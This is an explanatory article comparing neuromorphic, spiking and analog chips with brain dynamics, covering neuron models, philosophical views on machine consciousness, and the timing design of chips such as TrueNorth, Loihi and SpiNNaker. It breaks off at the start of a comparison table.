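# Neuromorphic, spiking and analog hardware compared with the dynamics of the brain

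## Neurons, computers and brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic hardware is computing hardware organised, more or less closely, like a nervous system. Engineers have built it since the 1980s, largely because brains do a great deal on a few watts. It now also comes up in a dispute about consciousness, because some philosophers and neuroscientists think that experience depends on physical features of living brains that an ordinary computer lacks whatever program it runs. A neuromorphic chip might supply some of these features. To judge how far it does, readers need to know roughly what a nerve cell does, what a computer does instead, and which parts of the cell the chip's designers copied.

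### The neuron and its equation

A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals from other cells through branching fibres called dendrites, combines them in its cell body, and sends the result along a thin fibre called the axon. *Neuronal Dynamics*, a textbook of mathematical neuroscience by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, states that a single neuron in the vertebrate cortex often connects to more than 10,000 others.

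A fatty membrane encloses the cell, and the voltage across it is called the membrane potential. This voltage comes from ions, the charged atoms dissolved in the fluid on either side. Potassium is much more concentrated inside the cell than outside, and the resting membrane lets it through easily, so it diffuses out. Each positive ion that leaves makes the inside more negative, until the inward electrical pull balances the outward diffusion. Sodium, which is plentiful outside, leaks in and shifts the balance slightly. According to Byrne's *Resting Potentials and Action Potentials*, the membrane is about 100 times as permeable to potassium as to sodium. The resulting resting potential is between −40 and −80 millivolts, depending on the type of cell.

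A neuron fires when inputs raise its membrane potential to a threshold. Sodium channels open and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further. According to the online neuroscience notes *Take away lessons*, the sodium channels then close, potassium channels open, and potassium flows out, bringing the voltage down to slightly below where it started. This event is called a spike, or action potential. It lasts one or two milliseconds and is about 100 millivolts high. A stronger stimulus makes spikes more frequent but not larger. Each stretch of axon triggers the next, so the spike reaches the far end undiminished, like the flame on a burning fuse, as Byrne puts it.

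The axon ends at a synapse, the junction with another cell. In the most common kind, the two cells do not quite touch. The spike causes the axon's tip to release a chemical into the gap. Receptors on the receiving cell detect the chemical and ion channels open there, which raises or lowers that cell's membrane potential. One excitatory spike raises it by about 1 millivolt. The threshold is 20 to 30 millivolts above rest, and Gerstner and colleagues estimate that 20 to 50 spikes have to arrive within a short time to make the cell fire.

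Neurons use two kinds of signal. A spike is all-or-nothing but can occur at any moment, while the membrane potential varies smoothly between spikes. The Caltech engineer Carver Mead (1987), in *Neural Hardware for Vision*, described nerve pulses as "digital in amplitude but analog in time".

The simplest equation in common use that keeps both sides of this is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Börgers, in *Linear Integrate-and-Fire (LIF) Neurons*, traces it to Louis Lapicque, who proposed it in 1907, nearly half a century before Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published their famous account of the nerve impulse. EPFL's *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a chapter from the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, derives it from two electrical components. The membrane is a good insulator with conducting fluid on both sides, so it stores charge, as a capacitor does. It is not a perfect insulator,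 so the charge leaks away, as it would through a resistor. A current I that enters the cell has to divide between the two. One part, (V − V_rest)/R, leaks out through the resistance R, and the remainder, C dV/dt, charges the capacitance C. Add the two parts, set the sum equal to I, multiply by R, and the result is

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

Here V is the membrane potential, dV/dt is the rate at which it changes, and V_rest is the resting potential. The term −(V − V_rest) is the leak, which returns the voltage to rest faster the further it has moved away. The term R I is the effect of the input current. The time constant τ, equal to R times C, sets how quickly the voltage changes. For a typical neuron τ is about 10 milliseconds, so only about 5 per cent of a brief input's effect remains after 30 milliseconds.

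The model needs a separate rule to produce spikes, because the equation does not generate them. When V reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets V to a lower value, and the equation applies again from there. Under a steady current, V climbs towards V_rest + R I. The model neuron fires at regular intervals if that value is above the threshold and never fires if it is below. If the current is 1.5 times the minimum needed to bring V to threshold, and the reset returns V to rest, the interval is τ times the natural logarithm of 3, or about 11 milliseconds.

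This is a drastic simplification. The model leaves out ion channels. It also leaves out the shape of the spike, on the argument that all of a neuron's spikes look alike, so only their occurrence and timing can carry information. According to the teaching site Neuromatch, the model also assumes that inputs add up linearly, and its voltage near the threshold changes much more slowly than a real neuron's. Still, much neuromorphic hardware starts from this equation or an elaboration of it.

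### The ordinary computer

A conventional computer stores both its data and its program, a list of instructions, in memory as patterns of 1s and 0s. A separate processor fetches an instruction and the numbers it refers to, carries out the instruction, and writes the result back to memory. A clock, which is a circuit that produces a regular electrical beat, typically billions of times a second, keeps the parts in step. The voltages inside the chip vary continuously between beats, but designers build the circuit so that no part of it acts on a stored value until the voltages have settled into a clear high or low. How the voltages changed before settling therefore doesn't affect the result.

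Digital computation uses a lot of energy. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*, Mead (1990) complained that engineers reduce all the physics of a transistor to a 1 or a 0 and then rebuild multiplication out of logic gates, which takes about 10,000 transistor switchings per operation. In *Neuromorphic Engineering*, Mead (2022) finds that most of the energy on a digital chip goes into charging the wires that move data, and that sending a signal off the chip takes at least a thousand times more energy.

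A digital computer restores the signal to a clean 1 or 0 at each step, so small electrical errors do not accumulate. The same algorithm therefore gives the same result on different machines. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, treats this separation of software from hardware as a core principle of computer science. In Alan Turing's underlying theory, a computation is the manipulation of a finite set of symbols by a finite set of rules. The order of the steps matters but their timing does not, so a calculation that takes a microsecond on one machine and a week on another is the same calculation. A neuron's response to two inputs, by contrast, depends on how many milliseconds separate them.

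### The silicon retina and what followed

Mead was already well known for his methods of designing chips with very large numbers of transistors when he taught a course on "The Physics of Computation" with the physicists Richard Feynman and John Hopfield in the early 1980s. The Los Angeles Times (1989) credited the course with completely changing his view of silicon. But when Mead accepted a prize named after his late student Misha Mahowald, he credited her, saying that the silicon retina had been her idea and that she "basically dragged me into neurobiology" (Caltech, *Carver Mead Earns Lifetime Contribution Award for Neuromorphic Engineering*).

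The work was based on the observation that a transistor at low voltages behaves rather like a patch of nerve membrane. In both, charged particles have to cross an energy barrier, a voltage raises or lowers the barrier, and the current grows exponentially with that voltage. Digital designers use only the two ends of this curve, on and off, while Mead's group used the continuous range between them.

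*A Silicon Model of Early Visual Processing* (Mead and Mahowald, 1988) describes a chip with a grid of 48 by 48 light sensors. Each sensor produces a voltage proportional to the logarithm of the light it receives. A mesh of resistive elements connects each sensor to its six neighbours, and as current spreads through the mesh, the voltage at every point settles to a weighted average of the light nearby. An amplifier then outputs the difference between the sensor's voltage and this local average. The averaging happens through the flow of current, without a program. The chip used 100 microwatts. When the researchers flashed spots of light at it, its output rose and sagged much like a recording from a salamander's retina, although the chip's response took tens of milliseconds and the salamander cell's took about a second.

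Mead wanted to use the organising principles of the nervous system rather than copy a retina. He wrote in the 1987 article that one could no more copy a nervous system than build a flying machine with feathers and flapping wings. In 1990, in the paper where he introduced the name "neuromorphic systems", he wrote that electronics could emulate anything the nervous system does, provided people understood the principles of neural information processing. This claim about information processing leaves open whether experience is a matter of information processing at all.

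The word "neuromorphic" now covers more than circuits like Mead's. Digital spiking chips, such as Intel's Loihi, calculate the states of model neurons in binary arithmetic and send pulses between them only when a neuron fires. Analog neuron circuits use the voltage on a capacitor as the membrane potential. Analog memory arrays store the connection strengths of a neural network as electrical conductances, and they multiply and add by passing currents through them. These arrays are designed more to avoid moving data than to imitate neurons. Some laboratories depart further from conventional chips and use materials, such as tangles of nanowires, whose physical response to an input performs part of the computation.

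### Two views of consciousness

In this dispute, "consciousness" means experience. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Intelligence, by contrast, concerns what a system can do.

Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on a system's organisation, meaning how its internal states interact with its inputs, its outputs and one another. Computational functionalism adds that this organisation is computational, so performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. If that is correct, a neuromorphic chip is in principle no better a candidate for consciousness than a laptop that performs the same computations, though it may use less energy.

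Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems. The term is John Searle's, and according to Seth, Searle used it to mean that conscious states are higher-level properties of lower-level neurobiological states and can't be reduced to them. The term is now used more broadly, and its meaning is less settled. Seth uses it to mean that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them, and he allows that life need not be carbon-based. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) uses it for the weaker view that the biological details of nervous systems might affect whether something has a mind, and he can imagine suitable hardware that "might not be fully alive". This difference matters for chips because none are alive, but some share physical features with neurons.

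Godfrey-Smith claims that what a system does depends on its physical make-up, so a brain has activities that no programming will produce in a computer. He explicitly rejects reading biological naturalism as the belief that living matter has some special ingredient. Nor does he claim that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and yet differ in consciousness because of their material. He and the computational functionalist disagree over whether the brain's extra activities matter for consciousness.

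A position between the two camps is that consciousness might depend on functional organisation that is not computational. Seth lists candidates from the brain, including continuous electromagnetic fields, fine-grained timing and chemicals that diffuse freely through tissue. Someone who takes this position has no reason to insist on living cells as such, but has reason to look closely at the hardware.

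### Simulation and realisation

A computer can simulate the missing activities, at least approximately, by calculating a description of them. For many processes, however, simulating the process does not realise it, which would mean making it actually take place in the machine. Seth's examples are a rainstorm and digestion. A forecasting program may predict a storm to the millimetre, but "nothing gets wet" in the computer, and a model of the stomach does not break down any food.

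For some other processes, simulating the process is the same as carrying it out. A program that simulates a pocket calculator adding two numbers does add them, because addition is a computation. Examples such as rain and digestion therefore do not refute computational functionalism. A good enough simulation of a brain would be conscious if consciousness is like addition, but no simulation would be if it is like digestion. One reply is that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person, but Seth points out that this assumes computation is enough for experience, which is the point in dispute.

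The membrane equation can be simulated in software or reproduced physically in a circuit. Neuromatch has students simulate it with a short program that calculates dV/dt from V, multiplies it by a small time step, adds the result to V, and repeats. This produces a series of numbers that describe a voltage, but nothing in the computer need be charging up to those voltages. When a current flows into a capacitor and a resistor wired in parallel, a real voltage rises and leaks away continuously along the curve that the equation gives, and nothing calculates it. Mead's group made much the same distinction in *Implementing Neural Architectures Using Analog VLSI Circuits* (Maher, DeWeerth and colleagues, 1989), writing that analog chips allowed them to emulate biological systems as well as simulate them.

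Godfrey-Smith makes a similar point about the slow electrical rhythms that span large parts of a brain. A computer can perform calculations that represent such rhythms, but this "is not the same as having these rhythms as part of the machine itself". If experience depends on such a process, it matters whether a chip has the process or only runs a description of it, and two machines with identical outputs could differ in this respect.

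A capacitor and a resistor reproduce little of a neuron beyond its stored charge and leak. They have no ion channels, and they do not metabolise or repair themselves. Seth accepts that implementing the brain mechanisms underlying consciousness at the right level of detail would by definition produce consciousness. He doubts that the line between simulating and implementing is sharp, since a physical model can include more or less of the original. Nobody knows what the right level of detail is. Reproducing the membrane voltage might be enough, or a device might also need the ion flows that produce the voltage, or even the living cell that keeps the ions out of balance.

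## The brain dynamics that biological views tie to experience

The brain has too much biology to test a chip against all of it, but some defenders of biological views have proposed specific features that could matter for experience. Godfrey-Smith thinks that large-scale electrical rhythms are part of the physical basis of experience. The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru point to how brain processes of very different sizes depend on one another. The philosopher Ned Block has suggested that nervous systems' constant switching between electrical and chemical signals may matter. The evidence for these proposals is uneven, and a machine could satisfy one and fail the others.

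### Whether such details can matter

A thought experiment that the philosopher David Chalmers developed in detail seems to rule out all of these proposals in advance. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with artificial devices that play the same roles, and the person goes on talking and acting as before. It would be odd if the person's experience faded away without any outward sign, so experience seems to depend on the roles and not on the material.

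Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, answers that the replacement devices would not do exactly what the neurons do. One might respond a millisecond late, or two processes that used to coincide might drift slightly apart. These tiny differences accumulate as more neurons are replaced. Chalmers replies that neurons are noisy, so a device only has to produce a result that the neuron might have produced. Godfrey-Smith responds that neurons also change as a result of their own activity and never respond to the same stimulus twice in quite the same way. Comparing a neuron and a device on a single operation therefore misses the divergence that builds up over time. Block rejects the thought experiment for a different reason. He thinks that inferring unchanged experience from unchanged behaviour begs the question.

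This removes a reason for thinking that biological details can't matter but, as Godfrey-Smith says, it doesn't show that they do. If he is right that functional similarity is a matter of degree, a chip can also share a feature with the brain to a greater or lesser degree, and a plain yes or no will often be the wrong answer to whether it shares that feature.

### Rhythms and the many sides of experience

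Godfrey-Smith's view starts from two kinds of activity in nervous systems. One is cell-to-cell signalling through spikes and synapses. The other is slower and more diffuse, with ions moving back and forth across the membranes of very many cells in a coordinated way, mostly too weakly to set off spikes. This movement produces rhythms that electrodes on the scalp can record as an electroencephalogram (EEG). The rhythms influence when neurons fire, and the firing influences the rhythms. Godfrey-Smith accepts that the physical basis of the rhythms is controversial, but he denies that they are just the cell-to-cell signals measured at a larger scale. He conjectures that the combination of the two kinds of activity is central to the biology of felt experience.

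He calls this the "neural dynamics of subjectivity" view. Its second part concerns having a point of view. Evolution gives animals senses, ways of acting, and processing that connects the two, and he thinks an artificial system would need these as well as the dynamics.

In Godfrey-Smith's view, brain rhythms have the right form to explain experience because both combine many influences at once. A person may be attending to one thing, but their experience also includes background sounds, the feel of the body, a mood and a level of energy. He calls the total an experiential profile. If brain activity consists largely of spontaneous large-scale patterns, which the senses and the state of the body modulate, then its state at any moment would jointly reflect what the animal sees, what it touches and how tired it is.

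The resemblance is suggestive but weak evidence, because the weather over a city also depends on many influences at once, and nobody infers from this that the air has experiences. Godfrey-Smith describes this part of his case as speculative and says it draws on everyday life rather than experiments.

### The fly experiments

Godfrey-Smith's experimental evidence comes largely from fruit flies, in work from Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory at the University of Queensland. In an early experiment he describes, published in 2003, van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved a shape through a fly's visual field while recording electrical activity in its brain. They found an oscillation at 20 to 30 hertz (cycles per second), known as the beta range, and a slower wave. The fast oscillation depended on the object's shape, changed with reward, and was much weaker when the fly was in a sleep-like state.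 The slow wave depended on how the figure and its background were lit, did not change with reward, and persisted in the sleep-like state. The contrast suggests that the fast oscillation was more than the visual system's automatic reaction to movement, and it behaved as a signal connected with attention would.

Grabowska and colleagues (2020), in *Oscillations in the central brain of Drosophila are phase locked to attended visual features*, recorded from the central complex, a part of the fly's brain involved in navigation and decisions. In one experiment, the fly saw a large object and a small one, each flickering at its own rate. A flickering object produces brain activity at the same rate, so the researchers could measure how strongly the brain responded to each object. Flies usually prefer large objects, and at first their brain activity matched the large object's flicker better. The researchers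 then associated the small object with reward by using light to activate a reward circuit in the fly's brain. Afterward, the flies were more likely to attend to the small object.

The 20 to 30 hertz oscillation changed too. It was faster than either flicker, but its peaks came to fall at regular points in the flicker cycle of the object the fly was attending to, which is called phase locking. When attention moved to the small object, the oscillation locked on to that object's flicker. Van De Poll and van Swinderen add in *Balancing Prediction and Surprise* that activating this circuit redirects flies to novel objects, whether or not those objects innately attract them.

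However, the experiment manipulated a reward circuit, not the oscillation. The circuit may have shifted attention by ordinary cell-to-cell signalling, with the oscillation merely following. Godfrey-Smith concedes that changing the oscillations directly and seeing attention change would be more convincing. He cites work closer to this in people, where a scalp device made a slow rhythm more synchronised and participants did better at memory tasks. That is evidence that a rhythm can affect cognition, but it leaves open whether rhythms affect experience.

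Attention might also occur without experience. The review *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* warns that the flies' 20 to 30 hertz activity may reflect automatic sorting of stimuli that evolution has prepared flies to learn about.

### Rhythms as by-products

Many neuroscientists think that brain rhythms are by-products of more important activities. Godfrey-Smith says that on this view, the rhythms matter no more than the hum of an old computer. Neurons may oscillate just because of how cells work, and oscillators that influence each other tend to fall into step, as pendulum clocks do. Large-scale rhythms would then appear even if they did nothing, and would speed up or slow down as the important activities changed.

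Comparisons between species show that the association between neural rhythms and states such as sleep and attention is old or easy to evolve, but they can't show whether the rhythms influence those states or only result from the activity behind them. Flies, bees and octopuses have rhythms like ours, and jellyfish-like animals such as *Hydra*, which has at most a few thousand neurons, have simple ones. This might just mean that nervous systems oscillate easily. Godfrey-Smith is more impressed that the rhythms in flies, bees and octopuses also change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention. But a by-product of the activity behind sleep and attention would change with them too, in every species that has them.

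On another reading, the rhythms do something useful but contribute nothing to what anyone feels. They might, for instance, keep activity from getting out of control. This reading is harder to test because, if the brain can't run properly without its rhythms, disrupting them could abolish consciousness even though experience consists in something else. So the direct manipulation that Godfrey-Smith would like to see could refute the by-product reading without ruling this one out.

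He thinks the rhythms do more, perhaps organising and unifying the cell-to-cell signals. Rodolfo Llinás, Wolf Singer and Francis Crick defended a specific version of this idea in the late twentieth century, that fast "gamma" oscillations bind an object's colour and shape together in visual experience. Their proposal remains very controversial.

### Milinkovic and Aru's three conditions

In the talk *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic and Aru defend biological computationalism, a position between computational functionalism and biological naturalism but closer to the second. They agree with functionalists that the brain computes, but they think it computes differently from a digital machine. They argue that an artificial system, if one can be conscious at all, would have to meet three conditions: hybrid computation, scale integration, and what they call dynamico-structural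 co-determination.

Hybrid computation combines discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous processes, such as changes in membrane potential, and each shapes the other. Some neurons never spike and instead transmit graded changes in voltage. Milinkovic cites work from the 1990s that found graded signals can carry more information per second than spike trains. He says that brains have such continuous processes, while digital computers only approximate them.

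Critics doubt that this difference is important. Because digital computers store numbers to a limited precision, they can't follow the exact path of a chaotic continuous system, in which tiny discrepancies grow. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) points out that they can't follow the exact path of the atmosphere either, and argues that discrete computers may still capture what matters about the brain. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the exact path matters, since no brain repeats its own. It is less effective against Milinkovic and Aru, who think the continuous process is part of the computation, so even a close approximation of its path would leave the process out.

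Milinkovic and Aru hold that the brain has scale integration, meaning that what happens at each level depends on what happens at other levels. On their view, what a network of neurons does next depends on events in ion channels and dendrites, and these depend in turn on activity across the brain. Computers lack this integration because their software is separate from their hardware. Anyone who knows a program and its current data can work out the next step without knowing anything about the transistors, a property Milinkovic calls algorithmic closure. He admits that the program still needs the hardware to run, but the hardware makes no further difference to what the next step is.

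The third condition is that structure and activity shape each other. A neuron's wiring and ion channels determine what it can do, and what it has to do with limited energy affects which channels it has. Some neurons, for example, adjust their potassium channels instead of adding sodium channels, so each spike uses less energy. In a digital machine, running a program does not physically alter the transistors' structure and logic, as Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* notes. Other presentations of the theory list the conditions differently. In Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), Milinkovic gives the third feature as metabolic grounding, meaning that limits on energy shape how the brain computes. The two versions are connected, since he thinks scarce energy forces structure and activity to adapt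 to each other.

Milinkovic describes the three conditions as "at best necessary" and the list as incomplete, so a machine might meet all of them and have no experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that a material other than living tissue could in principle meet them. The weakest part of the theory is the inference that consciousness needs these features because brains have them. Some measurements do exist, however, for scale integration.

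### Measuring integration across scales

The measurements rely on a quantity that Barnett and Seth (2023) introduced in *Dynamical independence*. It applies to any system with many small-scale variables and a large-scale pattern built from them, such as a weighted average. The pattern is dynamically independent if its own past predicts its future just as well as the past of all the small-scale variables does. It then behaves like a separate system with its own laws.

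Dynamical dependence is the extent to which a pattern falls short of this. For a pattern Y that consists of a single number changing over time, a researcher fits one model that predicts Y from its own past and another that predicts it from the past of all the small-scale variables. The dependence is

F = ln(σ²_own / σ²_all)

where σ²_own and σ²_all are the variances of the two models' prediction errors. If the small-scale variables add nothing, the errors are equally large and F is ln 1, or zero. If the variance is 1.2 with Y's own past and 1.0 with everything, F is about 0.18. A program running on a computer should score close to zero, because the details of the transistors do not help to predict its next step. High dependence is what Milinkovic and Aru mean by scale integration.

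Milinkovic, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia*, applied the measure to EEG recordings from 14 healthy young adults, first awake and then unresponsive under propofol (four people), xenon (five) or ketamine (five). The researchers estimated the activity of 46 brain regions from the recordings and treated these as the small-scale variables. They then searched for the combinations of regions with the lowest dependence, using patterns of two to nine dimensions and starting each search from 100 random points.

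Under propofol and xenon, large-scale patterns of every size depended less on the regional activity beneath them than they did in wakefulness. Participants given these drugs later reported no experience, except for one vague sensation under xenon. Under ketamine, the dependence was higher than in wakefulness, and participants reported dream-like experiences. One remembered falling backwards into space and then discussing an abstract problem on a futuristic vessel.

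In wakefulness, many of the 100 searches found the same pattern. Under propofol and xenon, they found many different patterns, which the researchers call fragmentation. Under ketamine, agreement between searches did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that consciousness is associated with a "sweet spot", where large-scale patterns are stable enough to recur but still tied to smaller-scale activity.

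These results are preliminary because each drug was tested on four or five people. The statistical tests for dependence compared repeated searches of the same recordings, so their results can look very strong but provide little evidence about people in general. In direct comparisons, xenon and ketamine differed in their effect on dependence, but propofol and ketamine did not differ significantly. The drugs did not differ reliably in fragmentation.

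Milinkovic also reports in his talk that integration was high in wakefulness and in the drowsy first stage of sleep, and lower in deep sleep and REM sleep. The REM result fits the theory poorly, because people often have vivid dreams in REM sleep. If integration across scales tracked experience closely, REM sleep should look more like wakefulness or ketamine.

*Software in the natural world* (2024) notes that the measure can count random noise as dynamically independent even though noise has no causal structure underneath. Even at the "small" scale in the anaesthesia study, each of the 46 regions contained enormous numbers of neurons, so the study did not examine ion channels or single cells, which much of the theory concerns. And because the measure is calculated only from a series of numbers, an accurate simulation of a brain would produce similar numbers and get a similar score, even on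 a computer whose own levels are cleanly separate. To test a chip for scale integration, researchers would therefore have to measure the chip's physical states, not the states of the model it is running.

### Block's electrochemical proposal

At a synapse, an electrical signal becomes a chemical one and then an electrical one again. Block thinks this continual alternation might matter to consciousness. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* groups him with defenders of "meat-based" approaches, which hold that consciousness may depend on the mechanisms that carry out a computation as well as on the computation itself.

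Godfrey-Smith sees a simpler reason why brains alternate between electrical and chemical signals. A brain that used only broadcast chemicals, with no targeted connections, would be slow and might suit only simple animals. A brain whose cells were all joined by direct electrical connections would be fast but hard to rewire through experience. Chemical synapses between electrically active cells allow both speed and learning, so evolution would probably have arrived at them anyway. He doesn't think this refutes Block, since any feature of the brain has some evolutionary explanation. But he can't see how alternating between electricity and chemistry would help explain why there is experience, whereas he thinks large-scale patterns do help, because they resemble experiential profiles.

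Block objects that electric lights and other things around us flicker at many rates, and that flicker can affect the brain's rhythms. If the rhythms mattered much to consciousness, flicker ought to have obvious effects on experience, and it doesn't seem to. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but doesn't answer it.

*Competing visual flicker reveals attention-like rivalry in the fly brain* offers the beginnings of an answer. A fly saw an object and its surroundings flickering at 7 and 9 hertz. When the object changed shape while the fly was fixating on it, the brain's response at 7 hertz grew, although the flicker had not changed. So the brain's response depends on more than the flicker that reaches the eyes, and most background flicker may have little influence on the brain. But the evidence is thin. The effect at 9 hertz was unclear, and fixating and non-fixating flies did not differ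 significantly. The study also leaves Block's question open for flicker that people do attend to.

### Features to look for in hardware

Together, these proposals give eight features to look for in a machine. Each must be present in the hardware itself and not only in a simulation.

- Units that send discrete pulses to particular other units and so change their states. This is the feature that Godfrey-Smith thinks is easiest to carry over to a computer.
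- A physical quantity, such as a voltage, that varies continuously between pulses and helps to determine when they occur. Together with the pulses, this would make the computation hybrid in Milinkovic and Aru's sense.
- Slow rhythms that span much of the device, and that both affect the pulses and respond to them. Godfrey-Smith expects this to require something like cell membranes in the units, and hardware whose sizes and shapes affect the rhythms.
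- A shared state that many inputs disturb at once, in a system that senses and acts.
- No closed level. Predicting what the machine does next would require knowledge of its small-scale physics as well as its program.
- Activity that alters the physical structure carrying it, under limits on energy that affect how the machine computes.
- Timing that belongs to the computation. Milinkovic says that for the brain "computational time is physical time".
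- Signals that alternate between electrical and chemical form, as in Block's proposal.

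## Spiking networks on digital chips

Digital spiking chips resemble the brain most closely in how their units communicate. However, each unit's membrane potential is a number in memory that the circuits recalculate at intervals. The best-known chips are IBM's TrueNorth, Intel's Loihi and Loihi 2, the University of Manchester's SpiNNaker, and SpiNNaker2, which Manchester developed with the Technical University of Dresden.

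### From stored number to spike

Each chip contains many small processing units called cores, and each core has its own memory beside its arithmetic circuits. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (Rajendran, Sebastian and colleagues, 2019) describes a TrueNorth core with 12.75 kilobytes of memory for up to 256 neurons. The memory holds the neurons' membrane potentials, their settings, the state of their synapses, and the addresses they send spikes to.

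A digital chip replaces the continuous leaky integrate-and-fire equation with a rule for getting from one moment to the next. With V measured from the resting potential, a simple version is

V[n+1] = a V[n] + (sum of the weights of the spikes arriving in this step), where a = e^(−Δt/τ)

Here n counts the steps, Δt is the length of a step, τ is again the time constant, a is the leak factor, and a weight is the strength of a connection. The core reads a neuron's V from memory, multiplies it by a, and adds the weights of the incoming spikes. If the result exceeds the threshold, the core resets V and sends a spike. It then stores the new V and moves on to the next neuron.

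In TrueNorth, one circuit in each core updates all the core's neurons, one after another. Each neuron is a set of entries in memory, so no part of the chip is a particular neuron in the way that a cell is.

The newer chips allow more choice in the equation used to model each neuron. SpiNNaker and SpiNNaker2 use general-purpose ARM processors, so the neuron model is an ordinary program. Loihi 2 lets users write their own neuron models as short sequences of low-level instructions.

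A spike leaves the core as a packet, a small digital message that contains the address of the neuron that fired. Engineers call this address-event representation. The packet doesn't need to include the time of the spike, because it crosses the chip so quickly compared with how fast neurons operate that its arrival time is accurate enough. The receiving core looks up which of its neurons the sender connects to and adds the corresponding weights to their inputs. TrueNorth can also delay a spike by 1 to 15 steps, which imitates the time a spike takes to travel along an axon.

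This arrangement lets many neurons share a wire, because a chip can't give each of a neuron's thousands of connections its own. The chip's electronics are fast enough for this sharing to work. Loihi 2 also lets a packet carry a number as well as an address, so its spikes, unlike those in the biological model, need not be all-or-nothing.

### Keeping the cores together

A core should not begin one step while spikes from the previous step are still on their way to it. TrueNorth's cores exchange packets asynchronously, without a clock to coordinate the traffic, but all the packets must arrive before a synchronisation signal starts the next step. A step normally lasts 1 millisecond. Rajendran and colleagues note that sending this signal more often makes the same network run faster.

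Loihi and Loihi 2 synchronize their cores by passing messages between them rather than by a fixed signal of this kind. The cores move to the next step together once all of them have finished their updates and all the spikes have arrived. A step therefore lasts as long as the busiest part of the chip takes to finish, so a millisecond in the model has no fixed length in real time.

SpiNNaker's timing is looser. An arriving spike packet interrupts the core's program and joins a short queue. Each core has a timer that typically starts a round of updates every millisecond, and nothing keeps the timers on different chips exactly aligned. A spike that arrives slightly late may be counted in the next round, so two runs of the same network can differ a little.

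In all these designs, "asynchronous" describes how the circuits communicate, while the model neurons still advance in steps. Between updates, V stays unchanged in memory. On TrueNorth and Loihi, the steps also make the network independent of the hardware. If the model has no random element, an ordinary computer doing the same arithmetic will produce exactly the same spikes. This is the algorithmic closure that Milinkovic and Aru think brains lack.

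### How large the systems are

In 2014 IBM presented TrueNorth, a chip with a million neurons. Intel's first Loihi, from 2018, had about 130,000 neurons and 130 million synapses. By 2019 the largest SpiNNaker machine, in ten racks in Manchester, had a million processors, each able to simulate up to about a thousand neurons.

Intel's Hala Point system, announced in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and can hold up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. The Dresden group designed its large SpiNNaker2 machine for about five million cores. IBM's NorthPole chip of 2023 keeps memory close to the arithmetic units, as TrueNorth does, but runs conventional neural networks without spikes.

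Rajendran and colleagues estimate that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 10^15 synapses. By that count, Hala Point can hold roughly one neuron for every hundred in a brain, but only one synapse for every 8,000. Its neurons are also much simpler than living ones, so the neuron count overstates how close the machine comes to a brain.

### What a one-millisecond step changes

If a neuron has a time constant of 20 milliseconds and the chip updates it every millisecond, the factor a is e^(−1/20), or about 0.951. Without input, the neuron therefore keeps about 95.1 per cent of its voltage at each step. After 20 steps it has 36.8 per cent left, exactly as in the continuous equation, so calculating in steps adds no error to the leak itself.

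Rounding can make this leak inaccurate, however. Suppose the chip stores V as a whole number and approximates a by multiplying by 3,896 and dividing by 4,096. A voltage of 10 units becomes 9.51. If the chip rounds to the nearest whole number, V stays at 10 indefinitely. If it always rounds down, V loses one unit per step and reaches zero after ten steps, when it should still be about 6. Designers can make these errors negligible by storing V in finer units.

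The step has a larger effect on spikes. The core compares V with the threshold only at the end of each step, so a spike due 0.4 milliseconds into a step comes at 1.0 milliseconds. If another neuron should fire at 0.9 milliseconds, its spike also moves to 1.0, and two spikes that should have been half a millisecond apart become simultaneous. Spikes due at 0.9 and 1.1 milliseconds move to 1.0 and 2.0, which puts them five times as far apart.

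These delays can accumulate. This neuron should fire every 13.9 milliseconds (τ times the natural logarithm of 2) under a steady current twice the minimum needed to make it fire. On the chip it fires every 14 milliseconds, because each reset discards the voltage above the threshold. After a second it is about 10 milliseconds behind.

For many purposes this may not matter. The textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) estimates that a typical cortical neuron receives 50 to 500 spikes every millisecond, since each of its many inputs fires 5 to 50 times a second. Shifting one spike slightly will therefore usually change little. The book concludes that precise timing is less important for the average neuron, but that a single spike matters when it tips the neuron over its threshold.

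Learning is more sensitive to these shifts in timing. Under a common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires shortly after. When both spikes move to the same step boundary, their order is lost, and the chip's designers must decide how to handle ties. Shorter steps reduce all these errors. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the spike due at 0.4 milliseconds would be on time, but the chip would have to do ten times as many updates.

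### Which chips have continuous time

*From cacophony to hierarchy*, Shamil Chandaria and colleagues' framework for assessing AI consciousness, describes all spiking neuromorphic chips as if they worked in continuous time. It says they have "no central ticking digital clock" and that each artificial neuron operates on "its own continuous timeline", silent until it receives enough voltage from its neighbours.

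The remark about the clock is partly right for digital chips. Their cores can exchange spikes without a clock, but TrueNorth still needs a regular signal to begin each step. The claim about continuous timelines is wrong for all the digital chips described here. Their cores receive an address and add a number, so the neurons don't receive voltage from their neighbours either.

The description does fit chips with analog neurons, such as the early chip Spikey. *Six networks on a universal neuromorphic computing substrate* (2012) contrasts the continuous evolution of Spikey's capacitor voltages with numerical approaches. Neurogrid, DYNAP-SE and Spikey's successor, BrainScaleS, also have analog neurons, but digital circuits carry the spikes between them.

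| Chip | Form of the membrane potential | When it changes | Continuous timeline for each neuron? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | Number in memory | Once per step, normally 1 ms | No |
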